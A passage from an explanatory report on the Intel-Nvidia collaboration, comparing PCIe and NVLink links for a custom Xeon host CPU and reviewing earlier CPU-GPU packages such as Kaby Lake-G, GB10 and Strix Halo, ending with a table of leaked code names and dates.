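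"Alternatives" presumably includes Intel's current server CPUs. Saying this about a partner's main product is awkward, but it does not contradict the agreement, which left Nvidia free to develop its own CPUs. Nvidia also had Vera to sell in 2026, whereas Zinsner estimated that the custom Xeon was still about two years away. A finance chief speaking to investors would naturally focus on the product that could bring in money sooner.

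TweakTown wrote in May that the chief executives of both companies had confirmed the collaboration was still active. It did not quote Huang, and it described only Tan's statement. The photographs of the ceremony show that the two men were on good terms, but not that Nvidia had approved what Tan wrote underneath.

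## Specifications and measurements: joining an Intel server CPU to Nvidia GPUs

Intel and Nvidia have published no core count, memory speed or link speed for the custom Xeon. The best guide to what NVLink would add is the hardware Nvidia already sells. Some of these systems connect Xeons to the GPUs by PCIe, and others connect Nvidia's own Arm CPUs to the GPUs by NVLink.

### What a host CPU does while the GPUs work

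In an AI server that answers questions about long documents, the host CPU first reads the model from storage and copies it into the GPUs' memory. When a question arrives, the CPU converts the text into numbers, groups it with other users' questions and sends the GPUs instructions for which calculations to run. A single answer can take thousands of these instructions.

As the GPUs read a document, they store intermediate results in a key-value cache, which saves them from processing the whole document again for every word of the answer. These caches can grow large, and GPU memory is limited. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, the specification of its latest eight-GPU server, lists 2.3 TB of GPU memory, or about 288 GB per GPU. The Xeon 6 processors in that server support up to 8 TB of ordinary memory, according to Intel (2026). While a user is reading an answer, the server can move that user's cache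 to CPU memory and bring it back for the next question, which is usually quicker than calculating it again.

The tools that AI agents call, such as a database search, also need a CPU, but not necessarily the host CPU. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) describes Microsoft's "Fairwater" data centers for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building of CPUs and storage supports a 295-megawatt GPU cluster. CPUs in a separate building reach the GPUs over a network, so NVLink circuits would not help them. The custom Xeon is meant to be a host CPU, which according to Wong and Patel needs fast individual cores, large caches and plenty of memory bandwidth.

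### Eight GPUs or 72

At the September 2025 press conference, Huang explained why Nvidia's 72-GPU racks had no x86 version. Any x86 CPU had to connect over PCIe, which he said "has limitations in how far you could scale" (Zuhair, *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Confirms x86 & ARM to ‘Co-Exist’*). Buntz reported Huang as saying that x86 systems stopped at "NVLink 8" and that Intel's CPU would take them to "NVLink 72". The number is how many GPUs share one NVLink network.

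The same division continued in Nvidia's 2026 products.

| | DGX Rubin NVL8 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 72 |
| Host CPUs | 2 Intel Xeon 6776P (x86) | 36 Nvidia Vera (Arm) |
| GPUs per host CPU | 4 | 2 |
| Link between CPU and GPU | PCIe | NVLink |
| Link between GPUs | NVLink | NVLink |

The Xeon in the table is the standard model from the DGX B300, not the custom Xeon. Intel's March 2026 announcement makes the two easy to confuse because it describes the use of the standard chip under the heading "About the new Intel and NVIDIA collaboration". The announcement does not mention NVLink. Hardwareluxx's *Noch ohne NVLink* ("Still without NVLink", 2026) explains that the Xeons communicate with the GPUs and the network over PCIe.

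Intel has adapted the 6776P more modestly for host work. According to Hardwareluxx, the chip has 64 cores with a base speed of 2.3 GHz and can run eight of them at 4.6 GHz. Software can put urgent jobs, such as sending instructions to the GPUs, on those eight cores.

### Whether PCIe causes the limit

In both systems, the GPUs exchange data through NVLink switches, which are separate Nvidia chips, and not through the host CPU. When a model is spread over all eight GPUs of an NVL8, the heavy traffic between them already runs over NVLink rather than PCIe. To link more GPUs, Nvidia has to add switches, cables, power, cooling and host CPUs, but each CPU only needs to connect to the few GPUs next to it.

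Nvidia once planned a much larger NVLink network with x86 hosts. In 2022 it announced external switches that could join the GPUs of up to 32 DGX H100 servers, for a total of 256 GPUs. Each server had two Xeons connected to its GPUs by PCIe.

Other companies also put x86 CPUs in rack-scale systems. Microsoft uses Intel's Granite Rapids, a standard Xeon 6, with its Maia 200 AI chips, and AMD pairs one of its Venice CPUs with every four MI455X GPUs, according to Wong and Patel. These systems show that an x86 host can work with a large group of closely linked processors. However, they use different AI chips and different links between them, so they do not prove that a Xeon could replace Vera in an NVL72 without a redesign. A caption in StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8 Supports Intel Xeon 6 as Host CPU Option* (2026) indicates that Nvidia also offers an eight-GPU system with Vera, so that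 size is not specific to x86 hosts.

The limit therefore comes mainly from Nvidia's choice of products, which had some technical grounds. Nvidia built the NVL72 around boards that join one of its CPUs to two GPUs by NVLink, and a PCIe version would need new boards and give the GPUs much slower access to CPU memory. Huang was right about what customers could buy, but the move from 8 GPUs to 72 would come from Nvidia building an x86 version of its rack. The custom Xeon itself would provide a faster link between the CPU and the GPUs beside it.

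### PCIe and NVLink compared

Nvidia usually gives a link's speed as the total for both directions, while PCIe speeds often refer to one direction. Wong and Patel give 900 GB/s for the link between Nvidia's Grace CPU and its GPUs, which means 450 GB/s each way. Nvidia calls this link NVLink-C2C, for "chip to chip". For Vera, Nvidia doubled the total to 1.8 TB/s, or 900 GB/s each way.

A GPU normally uses 16 PCIe lanes. In PCIe 5.0, the version in the Xeon 6, each lane carries up to 32 billion bits a second in each direction. There are eight bits in a byte, so the maximum is:

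16 × 32 ÷ 8 = 64 GB/s each way

PCIe 6.0 doubles PCIe 5.0's bandwidth to 128 GB/s. Vera's link is about 14 times as fast as PCIe 5.0 and seven times as fast as PCIe 6.0.

The links between GPUs are faster still. Nvidia lists 28.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for the eight GPUs in the DGX Rubin NVL8. Each GPU gets 3.6 TB/s (1.8 TB/s each way), twice the bandwidth of Vera's connection to its GPUs.

NVLink-C2C is also cache-coherent, unlike ordinary PCIe. Processors keep copies of recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. If the CPU changes a number while the GPU holds an older copy, the GPU could calculate with the wrong value. In a coherent system, the hardware prevents this by keeping the copies consistent. Either processor can then read a few bytes directly from the other's memory without first copying a large block across. With PCIe, programmers usually have to arrange the copies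 themselves or rely on Nvidia's software, which moves data in larger blocks and can be slow when the two processors repeatedly alternate in using the same data.

CXL, an open standard that uses the same wires as PCIe, can provide coherence without NVLink, and Intel's next server CPU will support CXL 3.0. But the GPU has to support CXL too, so Intel can't offer a coherent link to Nvidia's GPUs without Nvidia's cooperation.

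### How long it takes to move 100 GB

The time needed to move 100 GB, about a third of one Rubin GPU's memory, shows the difference in speed. This time is the amount of data divided by the speed in one direction.

| Link from CPU to GPU | Maximum speed, one way | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s | 1.56 seconds |
| PCIe 6.0, 16 lanes | 128 GB/s | 0.78 seconds |
| NVLink-C2C, Grace | 450 GB/s | 0.22 seconds |
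| NVLink-C2C, Vera | 900 GB/s | 0.11 seconds |
| The custom Xeon | Not published | Unknown |

These best cases assume that the data is already in CPU memory, that only one GPU is using the link and that the link runs at its full rated speed. In an NVL72, two GPUs share each Vera CPU. If each GPU fetched 100 GB at the same time, the transfers would take at least 0.22 seconds.

The CPU's memory must also supply data fast enough, or an NVLink connection would be idle part of the time. Grace's memory delivers 500 GB/s, according to Wong and Patel, only slightly more than its link can carry in one direction. Vera's memory delivers 1.2 TB/s.

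The time saved matters more when the server moves data often. Copying a 100 GB model to a GPU takes about 1.4 seconds less with Vera than with PCIe 5.0, which is trivial if the model then runs for a week. Moving a user's 10 GB cache back to the GPU takes about 0.16 seconds over PCIe 5.0 and 0.01 seconds over Vera's link. A server that does this for thousands of users could save a lot of time with the faster link, although a server using PCIe could hide some of the delay by fetching one user's cache while the GPU works on another user's question.

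A faster link between CPU and GPU helps most when a program's data doesn't fit in GPU memory and the GPU constantly reads the rest from CPU memory. If the model and its caches fit in GPU memory, the link is idle much of the time, so speeding it up changes little.

### What researchers measured on Grace Hopper

Grace Hopper, which joins one Grace CPU to one Hopper GPU, was Nvidia's first product with NVLink-C2C. In *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC*, Schieffer and colleagues (2024) used a standard benchmark to time large transfers between CPU and GPU memory. They measured 375 GB/s from CPU to GPU and 297 GB/s from GPU to CPU, which are 83% and 66% of the link's rated speed of 450 GB/s in each direction.

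At the measured speed, moving 100 GB to the GPU would take 0.27 seconds instead of 0.22. That is still nearly six times as fast as PCIe 5.0's theoretical maximum, which real PCIe transfers don't reach either. The specifications are therefore a fair guide to the advantage for large, continuous transfers, but a poorer one for programs that read small, scattered pieces of data.

A faster link does not always make the whole system faster. *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures* (Vellaisamy et al., 2025) compared Grace Hopper with servers whose Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs were connected by PCIe, at different batch sizes (the number of requests the GPU handles together). With large batches, Grace Hopper processed the input to a small language model, Llama 3.2-1B, 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast as the PCIe servers. Not all of that gain came from NVLink, because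 Grace Hopper's GPU also has faster memory than the PCIe cards.

Grace Hopper lost its advantage with small batches, and the researchers identified the Grace CPU as a main cause of its longer delays. The GPU finished each short calculation and then waited for the CPU to send the next. Grace Hopper needed batches up to four times as large as the PCIe systems did before the CPU stopped being the limiting factor.

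Wong and Patel reached a similar conclusion about Grace from its design. A modern CPU guesses which instructions a program will need next and fetches them early. Grace's performance drops sharply when a program's active code is spread over more than 24 blocks of 2 MB each. Above 32 blocks, Grace discards its record of earlier guesses. Nvidia's tuning guide shows that rearranging a large program to avoid this can make it 50% faster. Wong and Patel say this problem slows AI work on the GB200 and GB300, two generations of Nvidia systems that use Grace.

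This gives Nvidia a possible reason to want Intel's cores as well as x86 compatibility. An x86 CPU that launched GPU work faster than Grace would help with small batches even if its link to the GPU were no better. But Grace is the wrong comparison for a chip due around 2028, because Nvidia has already replaced Grace's cores with a new design in Vera, for which it claims twice the performance.

### NVLink Fusion

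Nvidia's NVLink Fusion program lets other companies build NVLink into their chips. Nvidia announced it in May 2025, four months before the deal with Intel. A company can connect its own CPU to Nvidia's GPUs or its own AI chip to Nvidia's CPUs, according to CRN Asia's *Intel-Nvidia deal will create ‘new class of integrated graphics laptops,’ Huang says*. Fujitsu and Qualcomm were the first CPU makers involved, both with Arm designs.

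TweakTown reports that John Pitzer, an Intel vice president, said the custom Xeon would use NVLink Fusion. This fits Tan's description of a Xeon "fully integrated" with NVLink, and it means Intel can work from an interface Nvidia has already prepared for other companies. The link's speed is still unclear, because Nvidia has made NVLink faster with each generation and neither company has said which generation the chip will use.

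IBM built NVLink into some of its Power server chips, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA to Take 5 Billion Stake in Intel*, published when the deal was announced. The Summit supercomputer, which began operating in 2018, used such chips with Nvidia GPUs. The basic engineering for putting NVLink in another company's CPU is therefore feasible, although IBM's example doesn't show how quickly Intel can do it.

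ServeTheHome also pointed out that "custom" can refer to very small changes. Intel sells some large customers Xeons that differ from its standard models only in power use and clock speed. The custom Xeon must differ by more than that because it needs NVLink circuits, but Intel could add those to an otherwise ordinary Xeon. The companies have not said whether they are also changing the cores, caches or memory.

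According to Buntz, Huang said Nvidia would take the CPUs and "connect them into Superchips" for its racks. "Superchip" is Nvidia's name for a board that joins its CPU and GPUs by NVLink, so the custom Xeon would fill the role that Grace or Vera has now. If Nvidia kept two GPUs per CPU, each 72-GPU rack would need 36 Intel CPUs. Nvidia could choose another ratio, as it did in the NVL8.

### What Intel's server roadmap suggests

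Intel's next two generations of Xeon are the most likely bases for the custom chip. The first is Diamond Rapids, due in 2027. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Intel (2026) said that Diamond Rapids would have up to 256 cores, 16 memory channels and 128 lanes of PCIe 6.0. Intel did not list NVLink among its features. Roach (2026) reported in *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* that a server with a working Diamond Rapids was running at an Intel partner's booth at the SC26 supercomputing show in November.

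Coral Rapids is to follow in 2028, made with Intel's new 14A process, according to Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026). Tan and Zinsner said in January that it would restore multi-threading, which Diamond Rapids lacks. Multi-threading lets one core work on two streams of instructions at once.

Two things about Diamond Rapids would make it a practical basis. Its memory is fast enough for a quick link. With the fastest modules it supports, the maximum is:

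16 channels × 12.8 billion transfers a second × 8 bytes ≈ 1,640 GB/s

That is well above the 900 GB/s that Vera's link can carry in one direction. The Xeon 6776P has only eight memory channels and reaches roughly 410 to 510 GB/s, depending on the modules. If Intel gave that chip a link as fast as Vera's, its memory could supply data at only about half the link's speed.

The other advantage is the layout. Intel puts the cores of Diamond Rapids on one set of chiplets and the memory and input/output circuits on two others in the middle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores* (2026). Intel could in principle design a new central chiplet with NVLink and leave the core chiplets as they are. This would be much less work than designing a whole processor, though Intel has not said it plans to do this.

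Diamond Rapids' lack of multi-threading is a weakness, but it matters less in a host CPU than in an ordinary server. Wong and Patel expect the main 192-core version to be only about 40% faster than today's 128-core Xeon, partly because of that omission. Their estimate is for the chip's total output with all cores busy, while a host CPU sending instructions to a GPU depends more on how quickly a single core responds.

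If the custom Xeon is to use Intel's newest technology, Coral Rapids fits Zinsner's rough date of 2028 better, but it would make the schedule riskier. Tan and Zinsner said in July that Intel would begin trial production of its own products on 14A in the second half of 2027 and reach high volume in 2028. A version for Nvidia would therefore depend on a new manufacturing process, a new CPU and a link that Intel has never put in a Xeon. Intel has also delayed recent server CPUs. Wong and Patel recall that Sapphire Rapids, its first server CPU made of several chiplets, appeared in early 2023, although early roadmaps had shown it in 2021, and that Intel delayed Clearwater Forest from late 2025 to 2026 because of problems with stacking the chiplets.

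In January Tan did not tie the custom Xeon to either Diamond Rapids or Coral Rapids. If Intel and Nvidia keep to their early 2028 target, a version of Diamond Rapids looks more likely, because its cores should already be in production by then. Coral Rapids becomes at least as plausible if the chip slips to late 2028 or 2029.

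## Earlier chips: what they show about putting Nvidia graphics in an Intel PC processor

In a laptop with a separate GPU, the CPU and GPU sit some distance apart on the circuit board. Each has its own memory chips, and the GPU's are faster. Before the GPU can draw a scene in a game, the computer has to copy the scene's images and shapes into the GPU's memory over PCIe.

Intel and Nvidia want the x86 RTX chip to do the same work in a single package. At the September 2025 press conference, Huang described a "giant" SoC in which NVLink connects an Intel CPU to an RTX chiplet, according to CRN Asia. Tan said it would have unified memory, a single pool that the CPU and GPU share. In their joint release, the companies promised NVLink but did not mention unified memory.

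### One package instead of two

A single package saves space because the laptop needs no separate GPU or graphics memory. The manufacturer can make the laptop thinner or fit a larger battery. The single package also saves some power, since sending data a few millimeters takes less energy than sending it across a circuit board.

With unified memory, the CPU can pass the GPU the data's location instead of copying the data. The hardware site Chips and Cheese tested this in *Strix Halo's Memory Subsystem* (2025), using Strix Halo, an AMD chip whose CPU and GPU share memory. Strix Halo's GPU could read data set aside for the CPU as quickly as its own. AMD's RX 9070, a separate graphics card, took nearly a microsecond to reach data in the CPU's memory, which is slow for a processor.

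The drawbacks also come from sharing. One cooler has to remove the heat from both processors, so a game that works both hard may force one to slow down. The two processors also compete for memory bandwidth. The owner can't replace the GPU later, but this matters little in a laptop, where manufacturers usually solder even a separate GPU to the board. Laptop buyers are more likely to miss replaceable memory, because the fast, low-power type these chips use is usually soldered too.

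### Kaby Lake-G: Intel cores with AMD graphics

Intel has combined its CPU with a rival's GPU before. It announced Kaby Lake-G in November 2017 and released it early the next year. The package held a four-core Intel CPU, an AMD Radeon GPU and 4 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips with a very wide connection.

WikiChip Fuse's *Hot Chips 30* summarizes a talk about the design by Intel engineer Srinivas Chennupaty. Intel connected the GPU to its memory with EMIB, a sliver of silicon inside the package that carries many fine wires. This gave the GPU 179 or 205 GB/s of memory bandwidth, depending on the version. Only an ordinary PCIe link connected the GPU to the CPU, with wires less than two inches long instead of the usual eight to ten.

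Chennupaty's team could choose any existing Intel processor but not change it, so they had to connect the GPU through the PCIe circuits it already had. A custom link would have used less power but required new silicon and delayed the chip. Notebookcheck's *Intel Hades Canyon NUC8i7HVK (i7-8809G, Radeon RX Vega M GH) Mini PC* identifies the connection as eight lanes of PCIe 3.0, which can carry about 8 GB/s each way. The CPU and GPU had separate memories, so programs had to copy data between the two. Kaby Lake-G saved space, but electrically it was much like a laptop with a separate GPU.

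Even this modest combination required changes to the GPU and its memory. AMD had designed its GPU for a different kind of packaging, and the contacts on its underside had to change to fit EMIB. The memory stacks were too tall for a laptop, so Intel had them thinned.

Notebookcheck tested the fastest version in a small Intel desktop. In the 3DMark graphics benchmark, it scored between two laptop versions of Nvidia's GTX 1060, then a popular mid-range GPU. It did worse in games, running *Rise of the Tomb Raider* about 10% slower than the lower-power GTX 1060 and *BioShock Infinite* about 20% slower.

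The computer drew 135 watts while running *The Witcher 3*, compared with 107 watts for a laptop with Nvidia's GTX 1060. The shorter wires evidently did not make up for a GPU that was less efficient than Nvidia's. The x86 RTX chip might avoid that problem because it uses Nvidia graphics.

The CPU stayed at 65–70 °C in *The Witcher 3*, but when Notebookcheck fully loaded both the CPU and the GPU, the CPU reached 99 °C, one degree below Intel's limit, and slowed down while the GPU kept its full speed. Intel had left a wide gap between the two to avoid a single hot spot. Foveros, the packaging technology that Huang named for the x86 RTX chip, puts chiplets very close together, which helps them exchange data quickly but makes them harder to cool.

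### Few buyers and neglected drivers

Reviewers liked Kaby Lake-G, but few PC makers used it. PCWorld had called the chip a possible future threat to Nvidia's laptop business, but by October 2019 it knew of only five products with the chip, one of them made by Intel. Dell, HP and Acer built laptops with the 65-watt version. No laptop maker used the 100-watt version that Notebookcheck tested.

Intel withdrew the chip less than two years after its release. Intel's *Product Change Notification* (2019), dated 7 October, told customers that demand had "shifted to other Intel products" and set 31 July 2020 as the last shipping date. An Intel spokesman told PCWorld that the company was refocusing its products, and pointed to its newer processors, whose built-in Intel graphics were nearly twice as fast as before. This suggests Intel no longer thought it needed AMD's GPU, but neither company gave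 a full explanation.

Owners then had trouble getting drivers, the software that lets Windows and games use a GPU. GPU makers update their drivers often because new games expose faults or need adjustments to run well. At launch, Intel said that it, not AMD, would be responsible for the chip's graphics drivers, according to Notebookcheck's *Intel NUC Hades Canyon crams in a 100 W Kaby Lake-G CPU*. Intel also promised to provide them for five years, until about early 2023.

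| Date | What happened to the drivers |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | Intel released its last update for a year |
| October 2019 | Intel withdrew the chip and repeated its five-year promise |
| February 2020 | Intel began sending owners to AMD's website for drivers |
| June 2020 | AMD's newest driver no longer worked with the chip |
| Later | Intel prepared a Windows 11 driver and sent it to AMD for testing |

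The last entry is Klotz's *The Intel-AMD Kaby Lake-G Architecture Is Getting New Windows 11 Graphics Drivers*. The trouble arose because Intel had promised software it could not produce alone. *Intel Kaby Lake-G GPU Driver Updates Left In Limbo, Currently Unsupported* (Smith, 2020) pointed out that Intel's drivers were plainly a version of AMD's. Smith had expected that, under the original contract, AMD would have to provide drivers for five years and would be paid for them. The contract was private, so it may have included those terms and one company may have broken them.

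PC makers had shown little interest in Kaby Lake-G even before its driver updates stopped, a year after the release, so split responsibility for software probably wasn't why it failed. Shilov (2019), in *Intel Starts End-of-Life Plan for Kaby Lake-G*, expected its withdrawal to have little effect on PC makers because so few had adopted it. The driver trouble mainly hurt people who had already bought a PC with the chip, and it gave them a reason to distrust the next such chip. Split responsibility can still make a chip like this fail, because people avoid a gaming PC that may not run next year's games.

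### GB10: an Nvidia GPU with a MediaTek CPU

Nvidia's GB10 is much closer to the hardware planned for the x86 RTX chip. Nvidia developed it with MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone chips. PC Gamer's *Further details of Nvidia's GB10 'superchip' shine light on the complex collaboration* describes its two chiplets, both made by TSMC. MediaTek's chiplet contains 20 Arm CPU cores and the memory and input/output circuits, and Nvidia's contains the GPU.

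A version of NVLink connects the chiplets at 600 GB/s in total, or 300 GB/s each way. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025), based on a chip taken from a finished computer, confirms that the chiplets are separate pieces of silicon.

Because the memory circuits are on MediaTek's chiplet, everything the GPU reads from memory has to cross this link. The memory in the first GB10 computer delivers 273 GB/s, so the link's 300 GB/s is just enough. PCIe 5.0, at 64 GB/s, would leave the GPU waiting for data most of the time. If Intel also keeps the memory circuits on its own side of the x86 RTX chip, NVLink would make unified memory practical with a powerful GPU.

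GB10 first appeared in the DGX Spark, a $4,000 desktop for AI developers. StorageReview measured the chip's GPU at about 100 trillion calculations a second in a 16-bit number format common in AI, and about 208 trillion in an 8-bit format.

Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10’s Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side* tested how well the two processors share memory. With the GPU idle, the CPU waited 113 nanoseconds for data, which is quick for this type of memory. When the GPU was reading or writing 231 GB/s, the wait rose above 351 nanoseconds. Such waits slow a CPU more than a GPU, which has plenty of other calculations to do in the meantime.

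In October 2026 the chip reached Windows laptops under the name RTX Spark. Tom's Guide's *I’m benchmarking Nvidia RTX Spark LIVE* compares it with AMD's Strix Halo and one of Intel's fastest current laptop chips, which uses Intel's own graphics.

| Test (higher is better) | RTX Spark | Strix Halo | Intel Core Ultra X9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DMark Steel Nomad (graphics) | 2,912 | 1,895 | 1,483 |
| 3DMark Time Spy Extreme (graphics) | 6,060 | 4,689 | 3,226 |
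| Geekbench 7, one CPU core | 2,604 | 2,407 | 2,574 |
| Geekbench 7, all CPU cores | 23,610 | 20,856 | 17,223 |

Nvidia's GPU is nearly twice as fast as Intel's in both graphics tests, so Intel could benefit from an Nvidia chiplet even though its own graphics have improved a lot since Kaby Lake-G. Intel's CPU is about as fast as the Arm one on a single core but slower when all cores are used. The main reason to pair Nvidia's GPU with an Intel CPU in 2026 is therefore x86 compatibility rather than speed.

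Developers wrote most games for x86, so RTX Spark has to translate them as they run. Tom's Guide's *I benchmarked Nvidia's RTX Spark* compares its graphics scores to those of a laptop with an RTX 5070, a mid-range separate GPU. Windows Central's *Absolutely everything I learned while testing RTX Spark for a week* puts it slightly lower outside AI work, near an RTX 4070 or 5060. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* praises it for AI but says in its headline that gaming "isn't its strong suit".

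Translation, which an Intel CPU would not need, could explain part of the difference, since 3DMark's graphics tests give the CPU much less work than a real game does.

### Strix Halo: one company's design

AMD makes both x86 CPUs and GPUs, so it could design Strix Halo without a partner. It announced the chip in January 2025 and sells it as the Ryzen AI Max 300 series. The largest version has 16 CPU cores on two chiplets, and a third chiplet holds a large GPU and the memory circuits.

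Reporters expected the x86 RTX chip to compete with AMD's chips of this kind. Paul Alcorn of Tom's Hardware told Tom's Guide's *Nvidia and Intel 'seismic' deal live updates* that it would do so directly "by design". The joint release names no rival and says only that the x86 RTX chips will go into "a wide range of PCs".

Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Chiplet APU* (2025) compares Strix Halo with a laptop that has a separate RTX 5070 limited to about 75 watts. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, Strix Halo was 2.5% faster at 1080p with low settings, and the RTX 5070 was 8.3% faster at 1440p with medium settings. On battery power, the laptop cut the RTX 5070 to 55 watts, and it fell 7.5% behind Strix Halo at 1080p. A good shared-package chip can therefore match a mid-range separate GPU in a thin laptop. However, many gaming laptops give the RTX 5070 more than 75 watts, which would increase its lead.

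Sharing memory slows Strix Halo's CPU somewhat, as it does GB10's. In several games, Chips and Cheese often saw Strix Halo's CPU wait around 200 nanoseconds for data, compared with the normal 140. When the site ran *Cyberpunk 2077* at settings where the CPU limited the frame rate, a desktop with the same type of AMD cores and a separate graphics card was much faster than Strix Halo.

Strix Halo's successor, AMD's Ryzen AI Max 400 series (code-named Gorgon Halo), keeps the same CPU and GPU designs and raises the maximum memory from 128 GB to 192 GB, according to Tom's Hardware. HotHardware's *AMD Shows Off Gorgon Halo Ryzen AI Max PRO 400 Series* (2026) calls it a "mild refresh". AMD said that PC makers would announce computers with these chips from the third quarter of 2026.

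The next real generation of Strix Halo may arrive at about the same time as the x86 RTX chip, which Zinsner's March 2026 estimate placed in early 2028. HWCooling (2026), drawing on a report from unnamed sources, expects a version with new CPU cores no earlier than 2028. Wccftech's *AMD Medusa Halo “Ryzen AI MAX” SoCs To Feature LPDDR6 Memory Support* reports a rumored 2027–2028 release with a faster type of memory. If either date is roughly right, Strix Halo's 2025 scores are too low a target for Intel and Nvidia.

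### What memory bandwidth means for games and local AI

Maximum memory bandwidth is the width of the connection to memory multiplied by the number of transfers a second. Strix Halo's connection is 256 bits wide and makes 8 billion transfers a second. Converted to bytes, that gives:

256 × 8 ÷ 8 = 256 GB/s

GB10 has the same bus width and slightly faster memory. The laptop RTX 4070 figure below is calculated from the specifications in HotHardware's *AMD Claims Strix Halo's iGPU Memory Bandwidth Is Same As Mobile RTX*. The RTX 5070 figure is based on Chips and Cheese's finding that it has about 50% more bandwidth than Strix Halo.

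| Chip | Maximum bandwidth | Memory used by |
|---|---|---|
| Kaby Lake-G, faster version | 205 GB/s | GPU only |
| Strix Halo | 256 GB/s | CPU and GPU |
| GB10 in the DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | CPU and GPU |
| GB10 with the faster memory in Microsoft's laptop | 301 GB/s | CPU and GPU |
| Laptop RTX 4070 | 256 GB/s | GPU only |
| Laptop RTX 5070 | About 384 GB/s | GPU only |
| The x86 RTX chip | Not published | CPU and GPU, according to Tan |

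At 60 frames a second, Strix Halo can move at most 4.3 GB of data per frame, compared with 6.4 GB for the RTX 5070. Higher resolutions need more data per frame, which is consistent with the RTX 5070's lead at 1440p, although Chips and Cheese also raised the graphics settings for that test. Strix Halo's 32 MB of cache, which mainly serves the GPU, partly makes up for its lower memory bandwidth.

Bandwidth matters even more for running a language model on the laptop itself. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a conventional model has to read all its stored numbers for each one. The maximum speed is therefore the bandwidth divided by the size of the model. For a 6 GB model:

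Strix Halo: 256 ÷ 6 ≈ 43 tokens a second

RTX 5070: 384 ÷ 6 = 64 tokens a second

Real results come fairly close to this limit. In *STRIX HALO BENCHMARKS*, a user measured 23.5 tokens a second with a 9 GB model, for which the formula gives 28.

The shared-memory chips have the advantage when the AI model is large. Expert Reviews' *Asus ProArt P16 (2026) review* describes an RTX Spark laptop with 128 GB of memory and a more expensive workstation laptop whose separate Nvidia GPU has 12 GB. A 60 GB model fits easily in the first laptop's memory. In the second, 48 GB of the model would have to stay in the CPU's memory, and moving it to the GPU over PCIe 5.0 would take at least 0.75 seconds per token. The CPU could process that part itself, but that would also be slow.

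A model that fits in memory can still run slowly. Strix Halo could produce only about four tokens a second with a conventional 60 GB model. Many newer models avoid this by using only a small part of their stored numbers for each token, a design called mixture of experts. The same user got 69 tokens a second from one of these, Qwen3-30B, although it has about twice as many stored numbers as the 9 GB model.

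Intel could raise the x86 RTX chip's bandwidth by widening its memory connection. Most laptop processors use 128 bits, half the width of GB10's or Strix Halo's. Apple's Mac Studio reaches 546 GB/s with shared memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review*. But a wider connection takes more silicon, more memory chips and a more complicated circuit board, so it makes sense only with a large GPU. A 128-bit connection could be enough for a cheap x86 RTX chip with a small GPU, but the chip would then be no better for large AI models than an ordinary laptop.

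### What carries over to the x86 RTX chip

GB10 settles the main engineering question by showing that Nvidia's GPU chiplet can share memory with another company's CPU chiplet over NVLink, and that the combined chip works in a Windows laptop. Intel still has to build NVLink into an x86 processor and assemble the chip with its own packaging instead of TSMC's. Intel should have more freedom than the Kaby Lake-G team did, because Huang spoke of a custom CPU, not an unmodified one from Intel's range.

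The market for the x86 RTX chip is less certain. Huang said the chip would bring Nvidia into laptops with integrated graphics, a market it had largely left to others. Most of those laptops are ordinary and fairly cheap, and the earlier chips did not reach them. PC makers put Kaby Lake-G in about five products, and Tom's Hardware calls Strix Halo a niche product found in a handful of machines. The RTX Spark laptops that Tom's Guide lists start at $2,599.

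The three earlier chips are too few and too different to predict how the Intel-Nvidia chips will turn out. Kaby Lake-G had an x86 CPU but AMD graphics, GB10 has Nvidia graphics but an Arm CPU, and AMD designed Strix Halo alone. The new chips most resemble Kaby Lake-G in their business arrangement, because Intel will again sell a processor with a competitor's GPU. Intel dropped Kaby Lake-G when its own graphics improved, and it is still developing its Arc graphics. Tan did not say at the press conference what the Nvidia chips would mean for Arc.

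The 2025 agreement promises "multiple generations" of products, whereas Smith described Kaby Lake-G as a one-off. This should help with drivers, because if a new x86 RTX chip comes out every year or two, Nvidia has a reason to support the whole family. Most of the driver work for a new model will also benefit older ones. Nvidia also has to maintain Windows drivers for RTX Spark, whose GPU shares memory in a similar way.

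That incentive would weaken if the companies stopped after one generation, which is when owners would most need a firm commitment. Intel and Nvidia did not say in their release which of them would supply the graphics drivers, or for how long.

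## Leaks and unnamed sources: names, dates and specifications

Neither Intel nor Nvidia has confirmed a code name for the x86 RTX chip, or which CPU cores, GPU generation, manufacturing process or type of memory it will use. Zinsner's "a couple of years" is the only official guide to its release date. Everything more specific comes from leakers, reporters with unnamed sources, or writers' guesses.

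Intel gives each family of PC processors a code name years before release. Panther Lake is already on sale, and Intel has confirmed that Nova Lake comes next. The later names come only from leaks, which mostly put Razor Lake in late 2027, Titan Lake in 2028 and Hammer Lake in 2029 or 2030.

### Where the claims began

Dozens of articles describe the x86 RTX chip, but most of their details trace back to five sources. Moore's Law Is Dead and RedGamingTech are YouTube channels that cover unreleased chips, and RedGamingTech published its claims in *AMD's NIGHTMARE?!*. Jaykihn posts leaks about Intel on X. DigiTimes is a Taiwanese trade newspaper, and Erdi Özüağ is a Turkish technology reporter.

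| Date | Source | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Moore's Law Is Dead | Nvidia graphics in Hammer Lake in 2029, or in Titan Lake at the earliest |
| December 2025 | RedGamingTech | The name Serpent Lake, the Titan Lake link, Rubin graphics, N3P and "16x LPDDR6" |
| April 2026 | Jaykihn | Release in 2028 or 2029 |
| May 2026 | DigiTimes | Titan Lake due in 2028 |
| May 2026 | Moore's Law Is Dead | A slide listing two Titan Lake versions with bigger GPUs |
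| June 2026 | Özüağ | Release in the first quarter of 2028 |

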